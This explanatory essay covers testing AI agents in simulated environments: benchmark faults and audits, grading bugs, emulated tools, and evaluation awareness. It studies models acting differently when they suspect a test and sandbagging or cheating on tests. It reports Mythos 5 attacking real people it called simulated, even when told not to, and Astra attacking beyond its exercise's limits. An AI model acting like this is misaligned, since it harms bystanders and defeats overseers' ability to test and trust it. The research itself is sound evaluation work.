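The telecom tasks have a built-in check that other designers could copy. Each task consists of commands that create a problem (such as switching on airplane mode), commands that solve it, and conditions the phone must meet at the end. A program confirms that the phone meets the conditions after the full solution but not before. This catches tasks that nobody can solve and tasks already solved at the start.

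Such a check doesn't guarantee that the environment will keep working. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks in which an agent works on a computer by typing commands. Each task runs in a container, a sealed package of software and files that gives every run the same starting point. Before the release, people and language models reviewed the tasks and tried to cheat on them. Within months, *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) still found that 28 of the 89 tasks needed repair, some for more than one reason. In 57% of these, the instructions and the grading program disagreed. One program, for instance, required the agent to leave a database file unchanged byte for byte, which the instructions didn't mention. In 43%, something outside the container had changed, such as a software package or a website. In 29%, the task allowed too little memory, disk space or time.

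The team ran 19 agents on the old and repaired versions. Based on the overall trend, an agent that scored 60% on the old version would score about 64.5% on the repaired version. The rankings stayed similar, with a rank correlation of 0.958 (1 would mean an identical order), but some agents moved by up to three places. The two weakest agents lost accuracy. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so fixing them did little for agents that rarely solve hard tasks. A designer therefore can't correct old scores by adding the same few points for every agent.

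Time limits had a larger effect than many of the repairs. Two harnesses (the programs that connect a model to its tools) differed by 20 percentage points when running GPT-5.4, and the gap closed when the team allowed more time. With a smaller version of the model, the gap shrank from 30 points to five. The original scores had therefore partly measured speed, which is appropriate when testing a system for customers who are waiting for an answer, but a fault when testing one for overnight jobs.

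Buchanan and colleagues gave the known correct solution at least 1.5 times the resources it needed, so that it would not fail because a limit was barely sufficient. They also recommend rerunning that solution regularly, because their cheaper AI auditors were poor at recognising tasks that outside changes had broken. The retailer would have to rerun her own solution whenever her shop updates its software.

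### Looking for the faults

Reading every task by hand is feasible for a set of 115 but not for thousands. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent reported major faults in 25.7% of all tasks, 20.6% of those in agent benchmarks and 42.2% of those in safety and alignment benchmarks. When people checked 56 of the major findings, they fully confirmed 73% and at least partly confirmed 91%.

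Such tools also miss faults. Wang and colleagues' tool found 14 of the 21 faults that Terminal-Bench's maintainers had independently repaired. Buchanan and colleagues' tool flagged 71% of the tasks listed as needing repair, although that list had been compiled partly with the tool. Only 57% of the tasks it flagged were on the list. A designer can use an automated audit to decide which tasks to read first, but a clean result doesn't show that a task is sound.

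Estimating how many faulty tasks remain requires a random sample. *SALUS* (2026) describes a manual review of 200 tasks drawn at random from 1,534 in BIRD, a benchmark for writing database queries. The reviewers found errors in 68 of them (34%), which suggests a rate of about 28% to 40% for the full set. An update by BIRD's own team changed only 21 of the 68 faulty tasks.

The sample should include passes as well as failures. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026) reports an audit of a data-engineering benchmark that began with the tasks one agent had failed. This approach efficiently finds correct work that the benchmark rejected. But it can't find work that the benchmark wrongly accepted, so the repairs will tend to raise the score whether or not it was too low. It also misses faults in tasks that only other agents fail.

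In *Benchmark Factory* (2026), three engineers reviewed 58 verdicts, both passes and failures, on a random sample of coding tasks. They considered 40 correct, 13 arguable and five wrong. All five wrong verdicts were failures on tasks whose descriptions left out details that the grader checked for. This suggests the benchmark was too strict, and the finding deserves some weight because the engineers also reviewed passes.

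### Checking the score

A single faulty line of grading code can make a score invalid. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) examined nine benchmarks that require a system to apply written rules to a case. One of them, a set of 96 tax questions from LegalBench, accepts answers within about 10% of the correct amount. But the grading program deleted decimal points, so it read $259,487.13 as 25,948,713 and rejected it, although the correct answer was $259,487. Fixing the program raised the acceptance rate by more than 80 percentage points for each of three models.

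Xiao and Cai measured this by rescoring, which means keeping the models' answers and applying the corrected score to them. Only the score changes, so it must account for the whole difference. Rescoring also needs no new conversations. The retailer could use it to find out how many failures are due to τ-bench's requirement for exact text, if the transcripts and final databases were saved. Rescoring doesn't work for a fault in the instructions, because the agent might have acted differently if the instructions had been correct.

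Scores can also be too high. In a task from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of office work, the agent has to tell managers what their equipment will cost and whether the budget covers it. Xiao and Cai wrote replies with the right totals but the wrong conclusion about the budget, and these received full marks. In WorkArena++, an office-software benchmark, a scheduling task allows gaps of at most one hour, but the scoring program accepts gaps of up to 24 hours. Designers can look for such errors by writing a few answers that each violate one requirement and confirming that they all fail.

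Checking only the final result may not be enough when the answer key is a program. One reference program for a tax case counted a woman's father twice as a dependant and left out her own allowance. Each allowance was $2,000, so the total of $4,000 was still correct. Like the pendulum program with nearly doubled gravity, the tax program would give a wrong answer if the case changed, for example if she had no dependants.

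When a language model judges the runs, a scoring error may have no line of code to correct, so the designer has to compare the model's verdicts with human ones. Many published tests omit this step. Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between raters. The correction matters because two judges who each pass 90% of runs at random will agree on about 82% of them.

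A score without bugs can still measure the wrong thing. τ-bench's score may do so for a retailer that allows more than one exchange per order. The people who played τ-bench's customers also disputed nearly half of its results, which gives the retailer another reason to have its own staff judge some runs.

### Ways to build an environment

The environment premise holds only if the invented records and tools respond as the real ones would. The likely failures depend on how the designer built those records and tools.

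| Environment | What it tends to get wrong | What to look for in a transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Working copy of a system, with invented records | Leaves out rules, delays or features of the real system | A tool accepts an action that the real system would refuse, or the reverse |
| Container with frozen software | Falls behind the real software, or depends on something outside that has changed | Failed installations, missing files, runs that stop at a limit |
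| Recorded responses | Has no answer to an action that nobody recorded | An order still appears as active after the agent has cancelled it |
| Language model that invents the responses | Forgets or contradicts earlier responses | A customer's address changes between two look-ups |

Some of these faults stop the run, which makes them easy to see. The dangerous ones produce a plausible conversation. If the simulated shop accepts a return after 60 days and the real one doesn't, the agent will look competent in the transcript, and only someone who knows the real system will notice. So the retailer needs to send the same actions to both systems and compare the results, as well as read transcripts.

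A copied website stays the same from run to run, but it becomes outdated as the real site changes. The copy can also have faults that the real site doesn't. In WebArena, a benchmark with copied websites, limits on how often an agent could request pages prevented some agents from finishing. Using the live site avoids both problems, but changes to the site can make the score wrong. In the browser section of OSWorld, a benchmark of general computer use, Zhu and colleagues found that such changes had broken 13 of 46 tasks. The grading program looked for parts of a page that had since moved or changed names, so an agent could complete a task correctly and still be marked as failing.

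The broken tasks reportedly lowered one agent's success rate by 28 percentage points. Since 13 of the 46 tasks (28%) were broken, the drop could have been smaller for another agent but not larger. The comparison shows how far the score can drift from a live site, but not whether agents would do better or worse on an accurate copy.

### Tools that a language model imitates

Building a working copy of every tool takes a lot of programming, particularly for rare and dangerous situations. ToolEmu, which Ruan, Dong and colleagues described in *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (2023), avoids this. A language model receives a description of a tool and the agent's command, then writes a response the tool might have given. Another model judges whether the agent did something harmful. The team used it to test agents with 36 sets of tools in 144 situations.

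Human reviewers concluded that 68.8% of the failures found in this way could really happen. The rest were false alarms, because the simulation was unrealistic or the automatic judge was wrong. This is quite good for someone who only wants to know whether a dangerous failure can occur, because they can read each transcript and discard the unrealistic ones. It is much less satisfactory for estimating how often an agent fails. According to the automatic judge, the safest agent in the study failed in 23.9% of cases. If 68.8% of those failures were real, the rate would be about 16%, but it could be higher, since the judge may also have missed some.

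The figure dates from 2023, and newer models probably contradict themselves less often. But greater consistency doesn't give a model information about a particular company's systems. A simulated exchange tool can be entirely consistent and still allow two exchanges on an order when the retailer's software allows only one. One way to reduce contradictions is to have ordinary code keep the records and the language model write only the text around them.

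### Robots and their simulators

Robotics researchers can test a simulated environment directly by running the same control program in the simulator and on a real robot. Li, Hsu and colleagues did this in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) and reported a strong correlation between simulated and real success rates. A strong correlation is useful for choosing between control programs but not enough for predicting how often one will succeed. For example, if three programs succeed 80%, 60% and 40% of the time on a real robot and 40%, 30% and 20% in the simulator, the correlation is perfect even though every simulated rate is half the real one.

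*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) compared six test environments, ranging from a written question about an imaginary robot to control of a simulated arm through camera images. Six language models faced eleven tasks in these environments. In each task, a robot receives an instruction that sounds harmless but would cause harm in the robot's situation, such as clearing a knife off a board when the only free space is a child's toy box. Every environment included the information that revealed the danger.

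The models carried out the harmful action in 14% of runs in chat and 47% in the simulator. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, went from 2% to 80%, while the three closed models showed no measurable increase. Because the increase varies so much between models, a designer can't correct a chat result by adding a standard amount.

A language model judged the written answers, while a program read the state of the simulated world, and this change in scoring could have explained some of the rise. The judge's verdicts matched Alt's on 48 of 50 answers, and in the other two the judge had called a safe answer unsafe. Such errors make chat look more dangerous than it is, so they can't have produced the increase.

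The pattern also differed between tasks. The models put the knife in the toy box in four of 240 runs when they gave a single answer, and in 69 of 120 when they controlled the robot step by step. In another task, a curtain hung just above a candle the robot was supposed to light. The models acted unsafely in 57 of 60 runs when they answered from a picture, but in only 30 of 60 in the simulator. Alt notes that some dangers, such as the low curtain, are easier to see in one format than in another. The simulator resembles a real robot more closely than a chat does, but the study used no real robot, so the 47% is not an estimate of what would happen in a kitchen.

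### How much evidence is enough

Nobody has time to check every part of a simulation equally thoroughly. Engineers who simulate medical devices can decide how much checking to do using V&V 40, a verification and validation standard that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published in 2018. They first write down the question they want to answer and the simulation's role in answering it, which the standard calls the context of use. They then assess the model risk, which combines model influence and decision consequence. Model influence is how much the decision depends on the simulation compared with other evidence, and decision consequence is how much harm a wrong decision would cause. The greater the model risk, the stronger the evidence they need that the simulation is right.

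Morrison and colleagues illustrated the standard in 2019 with a simulation of a pump that moves blood outside the heart. They set different requirements for the computer model in two medical uses of the pump, because an error would matter more in one use than in the other. The simulation's credibility therefore depends on what it is used for.

For the retailer, the rule might work out like this:

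| Decision | Other evidence | Harm if wrong | Reasonable checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two agents to try out on staff | The staff trial | Small | A do-nothing agent and a few dozen transcripts |
| Whether the agent may draft replies for staff to approve | Staff read every reply | Moderate | Also rerun every correct solution and have staff judge a sample of results |
| Whether the agent may issue refunds unsupervised | Almost none | Large | Also compare the tools with a safe copy of her own system and hire people to play customers |

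The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles takes a similar approach. A manufacturer that relies on virtual tests must show that its simulation tools are credible. The regulation lists five properties to assess: what the tools can do, how accurately they reproduce real data, how sound their data and algorithms are, what training and experience their users need, and whether they suit the vehicle's intended conditions of use. Benchmark audits rarely consider users' training, yet a retailer who misreads a pass^8 as a pass^1 can make as bad a decision as one whose database contains errors.

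V&V 40 also calls for checking how relevant the validation evidence is to the intended use. For simulated customers, that relevance may change with every new version of the agent. If the retailer's agent gains the power to issue refunds, earlier tests in which it could only look up orders provide little evidence of how customers will try to talk it into giving them refunds.

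## Checking whether the AI system acts differently in a simulation

People often behave differently when they know they are being watched, which psychologists call the Hawthorne effect. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a similar effect in language models. The retailer's argument therefore depends on the same-behaviour premise, that the agent acts in the test as it would on her help line.

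An agent shows evaluation awareness when it recognises, or says in its reasoning, that someone is testing it. It shows simulation awareness when it treats its surroundings as simulated, whether or not they are. "Awareness" here refers only to a pattern in what the model writes and does, and doesn't imply consciousness.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) point out in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* that an agent's beliefs about its situation can distort a test result in either direction. An agent may behave unusually well if it suspects that its conduct is being tested, which makes the test understate misconduct. If it believes its customers are programs, it may behave unusually badly because it thinks nobody would get hurt, and the test then overstates misconduct.

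### Recognising a test and acting on it

Researchers who ask whether a model "knows" it is in a test may mean that it can distinguish tests from real use, that its output mentions being tested, or that it acts differently as a result. Only a change in behaviour violates the same-behaviour premise. The premise still holds if the retailer's agent detects that a customer has a placeholder email address, doesn't mention it, and exchanges the keyboard as it would for anyone else.

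Results on one of these questions poorly predict results on the others. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran eight experiments on 37 open-weight models. They tested 15 correlations between the results of different experiments across models, and only one was statistically significant.

An agent that can't recognise a test can't adjust its behaviour to one, so it is useful to check whether the agent can tell simulated chats from real ones. If a designer finds that her agent confuses the two, she has good evidence that it isn't changing its behaviour because it recognises a test. If it can tell them apart, she still has to find out whether it acts differently as a result.

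### Unrealistic surroundings and unusual tasks

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has studied what makes a model aware that it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes awareness caused by the environment from awareness caused by the task. A tool that returns obviously invented data is a fault in the environment, but a request that a model help change its own values may look suspicious however realistic the tools are.

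They tested four models in the role of a research assistant at an AI company, with opportunities to sabotage safety research. They used Petri, an open-source program in which another language model plays the colleagues and makes up the tools' responses. The standard version often looked fake, so they built a version that closely copied the instructions and tools of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

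To test the surroundings separately from the tasks, the team took records of real work that the Institute's staff had done with Claude Code. They had a language model summarise each job and then ran the same jobs in the simulated set-up. This gave them pairs of transcripts with the same kind of task, one from real use and one from a simulation. They showed models a transcript of each kind and asked which came from a test. Most of the models did worse than the 50% expected from guessing, and the best was right 62% of the time.

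The sabotage scenarios were much easier to identify. The models often explained that the situations were more sensitive and had higher stakes than the real sessions. The surroundings were therefore fairly convincing, but the tasks revealed that it was a test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* likewise attributes awareness in other scenarios to implausible tasks rather than unrealistic details. In those scenarios, awareness also disappeared when the researchers removed instructions for the model to reflect on its own thinking.

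If the task itself makes the agent suspect a test, its behaviour may still be representative. A customer's strange request, for example, should also make it suspicious on a real help line. But the test is representative only if the agent will meet such requests about as often in real use. Nobody can check that for the Institute's sabotage scenarios, because companies probably don't yet give models the kind of work these scenarios involve.

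The retailer can copy the Institute's design with little effort. She could summarise fifty real chats, have her simulated customer make the same requests, and ask the agent's model to pick the simulated chat from each pair. If the model does no better than chance, her simulated customers and tools probably don't reveal that it is being tested.

### Sorting test transcripts from real ones

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could distinguish tests from real use, using 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. For each transcript, the model answered several questions, such as whether the interaction seemed to have arisen naturally. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

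AUROC, the measure used to summarise the results, is the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each company's series did best.

These figures depend heavily on how researchers assemble the transcripts. In one experiment, models misclassified 41% of real sessions with Claude Opus as tests, compared with 60% of real sessions with Gemini models. A model will therefore seem better at spotting tests if the real transcripts it is given came from Claude. The figures also depend on the choice of questions, since those that work well for one model can leave another close to chance. Li and colleagues chose the questions separately for each model and partly corrected for the source of the transcripts.

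A model may also seem to recognise tests when it is only recognising an exam-like format. Nayan and colleagues checked this with prompts in which some real requests looked like exam questions and some test questions looked like casual chat. Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, scored 0.676 on ordinary transcripts but 0.508 on these prompts, which is close to chance. It labelled almost anything formatted like a benchmark as a test.

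Even a perfect sorting score would only show that a model can tell simulations from real use when asked. The model may not consider the question otherwise, just as a person who can usually tell an advertisement from a news story may not think about the difference while reading.

### What models say and what they leave out

The simplest way to check whether an agent suspected a test while working is to read its reasoning. In the Institute's case study, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility in 17.1% of cases when it reasoned before answering, compared with 36.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the Institute couldn't read its full reasoning, so that result isn't comparable.

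Counting mentions is difficult because models often raised the possibility of a test and later reasoned as if the situation were real. Petri also lets the simulating model rewind a conversation and try again, which it often does after the agent voices suspicion. Someone who counts only the final version will miss that suspicion. Souly and colleagues therefore reported separate figures for the final version, for any version, and for the average over all versions.

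If a model doesn't mention that it is being tested, that is only weak evidence that it hasn't noticed. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for internal signs of this recognition in six open-weight models. They took 16 pairs of prompts from an earlier study, with the prompts in each pair differing only in whether they suggested a real user or an evaluator. They then measured the average difference between the two versions in the models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it reads, and used it as a scale for other prompts. In every model, at least one layer separated benchmark questions from real chats with an AUROC above 0.7.

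For each of the same models, at least 93.9% of answers to the benchmark questions contained no mention of being in a test, and the internal score barely predicted which answers did mention it. The internal score may also reflect topic, style and length, which differ between benchmark questions and chats. It shows that the models had information that could separate the two, but not that they used it.

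*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking a model afterwards doesn't reveal whether it recognised the test while it was working, and the question may well have prompted the thought. The Institute's later investigation ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 through a set of simulated scenarios. The model considered in its reasoning that it might be in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it pursues the goals its developers intended, in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified such a test 45% of the time. The 2% is best read as a lower limit on how often it recognised the test, and the 45% is probably closer to an upper limit.

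### Whether awareness changes what the agent does

The obvious check is to compare runs in which the agent suspected a test with runs in which it didn't. Alt did this in SayDo, the robot benchmark whose instructions sound harmless but would cause harm if followed. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of runs in which its reasoning included a suspicion that it was being tested, and in 39% of the others. The other two open-weight models also acted unsafely less often in runs with such suspicion.

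This is a correlation, and the test format may explain much of it. Among runs with visible reasoning, suspicion appeared in 19% of those in which the model gave a single answer but only 6% of those in which it controlled the robot step by step. Single-answer runs were also safer in general.

A model could produce figures close to DeepSeek's even if suspicion had no effect on its behavior. Suppose a model acts unsafely in 20% of single-answer runs and 70% of step-by-step runs, whether or not it suspects a test. If it voices suspicion at the rates above and does twice as many single-answer runs as step-by-step runs, as in SayDo, it will act unsafely in about 27% of the runs where it voices suspicion and 38% of the others.

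Comparing runs of the same task in the same format would remove this problem, but a very obvious hazard might still make a model both more suspicious and more careful. Suspicion also doesn't always lead to caution. In one run, DeepSeek's model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that the test "probably wants the pour done", and then mixed two chemicals that give off a toxic gas.

An experiment that changes the agent's belief would be more informative. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models the same harmful requests with different descriptions of the situation. The models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. If the models were only behaving better in tests, we would not expect compliance to fall when they were told that the situation was real. The added sentences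 may have made the models more careful by suggesting that something was at stake.

Calling the situation hypothetical had the opposite effect on some models, and one complied 30 percentage points more often. This fits the worry about simulation awareness. The result also depended on the scoring method. A language model that judged the full answers found 21 significant effects out of 140, while a simple search for refusal phrases found one.

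Researchers with access to a model's activations can use a method called steering instead of changing the prompt. They find the difference between the model's activations on test and real prompts, then add or subtract it while the model runs. *Linear Control of Test Awareness* found that steering changed how safely models behaved, but that the effect differed between models. We therefore can't assume that every agent behaves more safely in a test. Steering can also affect more than test awareness, since Heidari and colleagues found that some strong settings made a model return empty answers.

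It helps to try such methods on a model whose reaction to tests is already known. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes an earlier experiment with a model trained to add type hints (short notes about the kind of data a program expects) only when it thought it was in a test. Steering the model towards real use made it add fewer type hints. This is evidence that steering can work, although a habit that researchers deliberately trained may be easier to switch off than one that arose by itself.

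### Making a test harder to recognise

If the agent can't tell a test from real use, most of these problems disappear. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried two ways to make Petri's tests more realistic.

The first, critique refinement, improves each message or tool response before the agent sees it. The simulating model writes a draft, and a copy of the agent's model criticises anything that looks like a test. The simulating model then revises the draft, and the copy picks the more realistic version. In the main experiment, four drafts each went through two rounds of revision, and the version picked from each then entered a knockout tournament.

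The team measured success by showing a copy of the agent's model one test transcript and one real transcript and asking which was more realistic. If the two were indistinguishable, the copy would pick the test transcript about half the time.

| Agent's model | Picked the ordinary Petri test | Picked the refined test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
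| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

The second technique runs the agent inside the real software that would connect it to its tools, such as Claude Code, and simulates only the tools' responses. In coding tests, this raised the figure for Sonnet 4.6 from 9% to 21%, but the other four models stayed at 3% or below. Using both techniques together worked best for every model.

These percentages are low partly because the tests were about dramatic situations, while many of the real transcripts were everyday chats. To keep the task the same, Ahlqvist and colleagues also recreated 50 real coding sessions from their opening messages. For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, the figure stayed below 20% with either technique alone. The surroundings therefore still made these tests recognisable, whereas the models in the Institute's April study could barely tell recreated sessions from real ones.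 Newer models may be better at spotting simulations, but the studies also used different sessions and set-ups, so we can't tell how much of the change is due to the models.

Making a test more realistic can also change what it tests. As the simulating model removed anything suspicious, some scenarios drifted from their original purpose, most of all with GPT-5.5. That model also showed less misconduct in the refined tests, largely because they no longer contained the blatant provocations that had led it to take drastic steps such as emailing a regulator. Sonnet 4.6 showed more misconduct because it went along with harmful requests hidden in routine work, though it had refused the same requests when they were made openly. We can't determine from either change how much awareness had affected the original results.

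The method also gives a copy of the agent's model some control over the agent's test. If the model is disposed to hide its misconduct, the copy could steer the scenario away from anything that would reveal it. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign of this, but they didn't investigate it in depth.

Alt used a method in SayDo that needs fewer resources. In early versions, models that faced a hazard immediately often identified the scenario as a possible test, so he put one or two harmless jobs before each dangerous one. The retailer could similarly have a simulated customer ask about delivery times before demanding a refund that the policy forbids.

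### When the model mistakes real people for simulated ones

In July 2026, the Institute was testing Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity exercise when the model took unauthorised action against real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. In its reasoning, the model described them as simulated characters. Järviniemi and colleagues wanted to know whether this false belief explained the model's actions.

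During long tasks, a model may write a summary of its work and continue from it. The investigators took the summary that Mythos 5 would have written just before a key step, removed misleading wording, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that its target was a real person. They then had the model continue from the edited summary. A simulator without internet access supplied all the responses, so the model couldn't harm anyone. In separate runs, they asked it directly whether continuing would harm a real person.

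With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that continuing would be harmful and outside the exercise, but it continued in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the investigators also explicitly told it not to attack, it still continued in three of 25 runs.

Correcting the model changed what it said when asked but hardly affected what it did, which suggests that an honest mistake did not cause the behaviour. The model often gave poor reasons for thinking the person was simulated. For example, it sometimes cited dates in 2026 as a sign of an invented world, although the year really was 2026. All the clearly invalid reasons that the investigators found supported the view that the person was simulated. The investigators describe this as a form of motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish its task. They suspect that training rewards this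 but say their evidence for that is indirect.

A model might recognise the follow-up tests as simulations, a weakness they share with any other simulation. The investigators left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the incident because its simulation awareness was too high for them to trust the results. They included it in a second study, which placed eight models in 100 simulated security exercises. In 89% of its runs, Astra stated that the responses from its tools were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for each of the others.

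### Does misconduct count if the model recognises the simulation?

Astra was right that the responses were fabricated. It also carried an unauthorised attack through to the final stage in 32% of the runs. One could argue that this is weak evidence of how it would treat real people, because security exercises often contain simulated targets and people do things in video games that they would not do in real life.

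Järviniemi and colleagues disagree and recommend treating such misconduct as important evidence. They argue that a model's claim to be in a simulation is poor evidence that it is in one. Mythos 5 made that claim about real people, and they cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for the share of its internal real-use traffic that showed simulation awareness. At that rate, a model would treat real surroundings as simulated in about 760 of every 100,000 sessions. A model that misbehaves whenever it thinks it is in a simulation would therefore eventually misbehave in real use.

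The simulated runs show how a model behaves when it treats its surroundings as simulated. The risk in real use also depends on how often the model mistakes real surroundings for simulated ones. If those mistakes were random, we could multiply the two rates. For Astra, 32% of 0.76% is about 0.24%, or roughly one in 400 situations with a similar temptation. This is only an illustration, because the two rates come from different settings.

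But Mythos 5's mistakes don't look random. They favoured whatever let it continue, so a model like it may be most likely to mistake a real person for a simulated one when harming that person would help it finish its task. In that case, multiplying the rates would underestimate the risk.

Another, simpler reason to take the misconduct seriously is that Astra's attacks went beyond the limits of the exercise it had been given. That is evidence about how well Astra follows instructions, whether or not the target was real.

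### Which conclusions survive

Good behaviour in a test that the agent recognises is harder to interpret. In the same 100 exercises, Mythos 5 reached the final stage of an attack in 60% of runs, while the later Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 never did. The later models also suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say whether the later models are better behaved or just better at recognising tests. Heidari and colleagues note that an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

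For each of the four kinds of conclusion about misconduct, the effect depends on what the agent recognises and how it reacts:

| Conclusion | The agent behaves better because it suspects a test | The agent behaves worse because it thinks nobody is real |
|---|---|---|
| This failure can occur | Survives, since the agent failed even when on its best behaviour | Survives only if the agent could make the same mistake in real use |
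| Agent A is safer than agent B | Favours the agent that recognises tests more often | Favours the agent that recognises simulations less often |
| It fails 3% of the time | The true rate is probably higher | The true rate is probably lower |
| It does not do this | Loses most of its support | Gains support, since the agent held back even when it thought nobody would be hurt |

Both effects can occur in the same test, and then we don't know the direction of the overall error. Awareness of being tested can also distort results unrelated to misconduct. Li and colleagues note that a model may deliberately do badly on a test of its abilities, or use what it knows about the test to cheat.

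If a retailer's agent stays within the refund policy in every simulated chat, the tester should check whether its reasoning mentions a test in the chats where simulated customers pressed it hardest. If it does, those chats are weak evidence that the agent will refuse a real customer. If the agent instead breaks the policy in some chats even though its reasoning mentions a test, the tester needs to fix that problem before the agent talks to real customers.

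## Listing the idealisations and their likely effect

A designer who checks all six premises will find that none is exactly true. She knows this about some of them from the start, because she made the simplifications herself. But an argument is sound only if its premises are true, so it is puzzling that a simulation with false premises can support a true conclusion.

*The computational philosophy* (Mayo-Wilson and Zollman, 2021), which defends the use of simulations in philosophy, reports a common objection to them: "Your model contains too many false assumptions to teach us anything of value." Mayo-Wilson and Zollman think most of the objections they hear are reasonable criticisms of bad simulations. A designer therefore needs to know which false assumptions would make a simulation bad.

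### How false premises can support a true conclusion

Beisbart illustrates the puzzle with examples from physics. Cosmologists simulate how matter spread through the universe by tracking artificial particles that everyone agrees do not exist. Simulations of fluids often include an "eddy viscosity", a kind of internal friction that nobody thinks the real fluid has, because the calculation can break down without it. The premises about these particles and this friction are false if read literally, and so are many of the conclusions.

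He offers two answers. The first is that the argument is about a model system, such as the set of imaginary particles. Its premises and conclusion are true of that system, and the scientist then makes a further inference to real matter. The second is to weaken the premises to the claim that matter is distributed *as if* such particles had produced the distribution, or that a system follows certain equations *approximately*. These weaker premises may be true, in which case the argument is sound and its conclusion is about the real world.

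If the argument is about a model system, the scientist has to explain why what holds for the model should also hold for the target. If the premises instead contain "as if" or "approximately", she has to explain why the target behaves that way. Beisbart leaves both explanations to further arguments, as he does with validation in general.

For a designer, the "approximately" answer is more useful because it replaces one broad inference from simulation to reality with several claims that she can examine separately. But "approximately" means little until she says how large the error could be and in which direction. Both are known for the textbook formula for a pendulum's small swings. The formula treats the sine of the angle as equal to the angle itself, which overstates gravity's pull back towards the centre by 0.7% at 0.2 radians and by 19% at 1 radian, so the predicted swing is slightly too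 fast. Anyone who knows this can use the formula for small swings and avoid it for large ones.

### A simulated vending machine

Nobody has a formula for the errors in a simulated business, but in one case people built the simulation first and the real business afterwards. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) tested whether an AI agent could run a simulated vending machine for months without losing track of what it was doing. They founded Andon Labs, a company that tests the safety of AI systems. Their agent starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day, and decides what to stock and what to charge. It orders goods by e-mail from suppliers whose replies GPT-4o writes. A second AI agent fills the machine and collects the cash.

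The simulation uses a formula in place of customers, so no customer can ask the agent for a discount. For each product, GPT-4o sets a normal price, the number of sales per day at that price, and how strongly sales respond to a change in price. Suppose the machine sells six cans of cola a day at the normal price of $2, and each 1% increase in price reduces sales by 1.5%. If the agent charges $2.50, which is 25% more, sales fall by 37.5% to 3.75 cans. The program then adjusts for the day of the week, season, weather and variety of products, adds random noise and rounds the result.

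The score is the agent's net worth at the end, which counts unsold stock at the price the agent paid for it. Over five runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218, while a person who tried the task once finished with $844. However, Sonnet increased its net worth in only three of the five runs. In the worst run, it tried to fill the machine before its goods had arrived, mistook the resulting error for a disaster, sold nothing and tried to report the daily fee to the FBI as a crime. Other models' runs also commonly failed because the agent treated an order as delivered before it had arrived.

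In the simulation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet more than quadrupled its net worth on average, although only one of its runs ended with more cash than the original $500. To conclude that it would make money in a real office, we would need evidence that office workers buy snacks roughly as the formula predicts, that suppliers reply roughly as GPT-4o does, and that every other simplification is also close enough to reality. Small errors can also build up. *AutoVend* (2026), a later simulated vending business, notes that many agent tests end with a finished conversation or transaction, whereas a seller's decisions affect its stock and cash long afterwards.

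### Simplifying for convenience and leaving out what doesn't matter

In *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007), Michael Weisberg observes that philosophers have not agreed on an account of idealisation. Two of his three kinds are especially useful for sorting the simplifications in a test. Galilean idealisation, which Ernan McMullin had described in 1985, makes a problem easier to handle, and the scientist expects to put the missing detail back when she can. The small-angle formula is an example. Minimalist idealisation leaves out everything except the factors thought to make a difference, and the scientist has no plan to put the rest back. (The remaining kind is the use of several incompatible models of the same thing, each good for a different purpose.)

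In Vending-Bench, the agent pays nothing for filling the machine. This looks like a simplification for convenience, and the designers could remove it by adding a wage. The silent customers are harder to classify. Backlund and Petersson kept each task simple so that the test would measure only long-term coherence. Leaving out haggling is reasonable for that purpose, since an agent can forget an order whether or not customers haggle. The omission matters more if the question is whether the agent will make a profit, because it removes one of the main ways a shop can lose money.

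A designer can justify leaving something out of a simulation only in relation to a particular conclusion she wants to draw from it. She also has to know beforehand which factors matter, and she may be running the simulation to find that out.

Knuuttila and Morgan (2019), in *Deidealization*, question the common assumption that scientists can simply reverse an idealisation by putting the missing detail back. They discuss four kinds of work this may involve, which they call recomposing, reformulating, concretising and situating, and conclude that models are much less flexible than the assumption implies.

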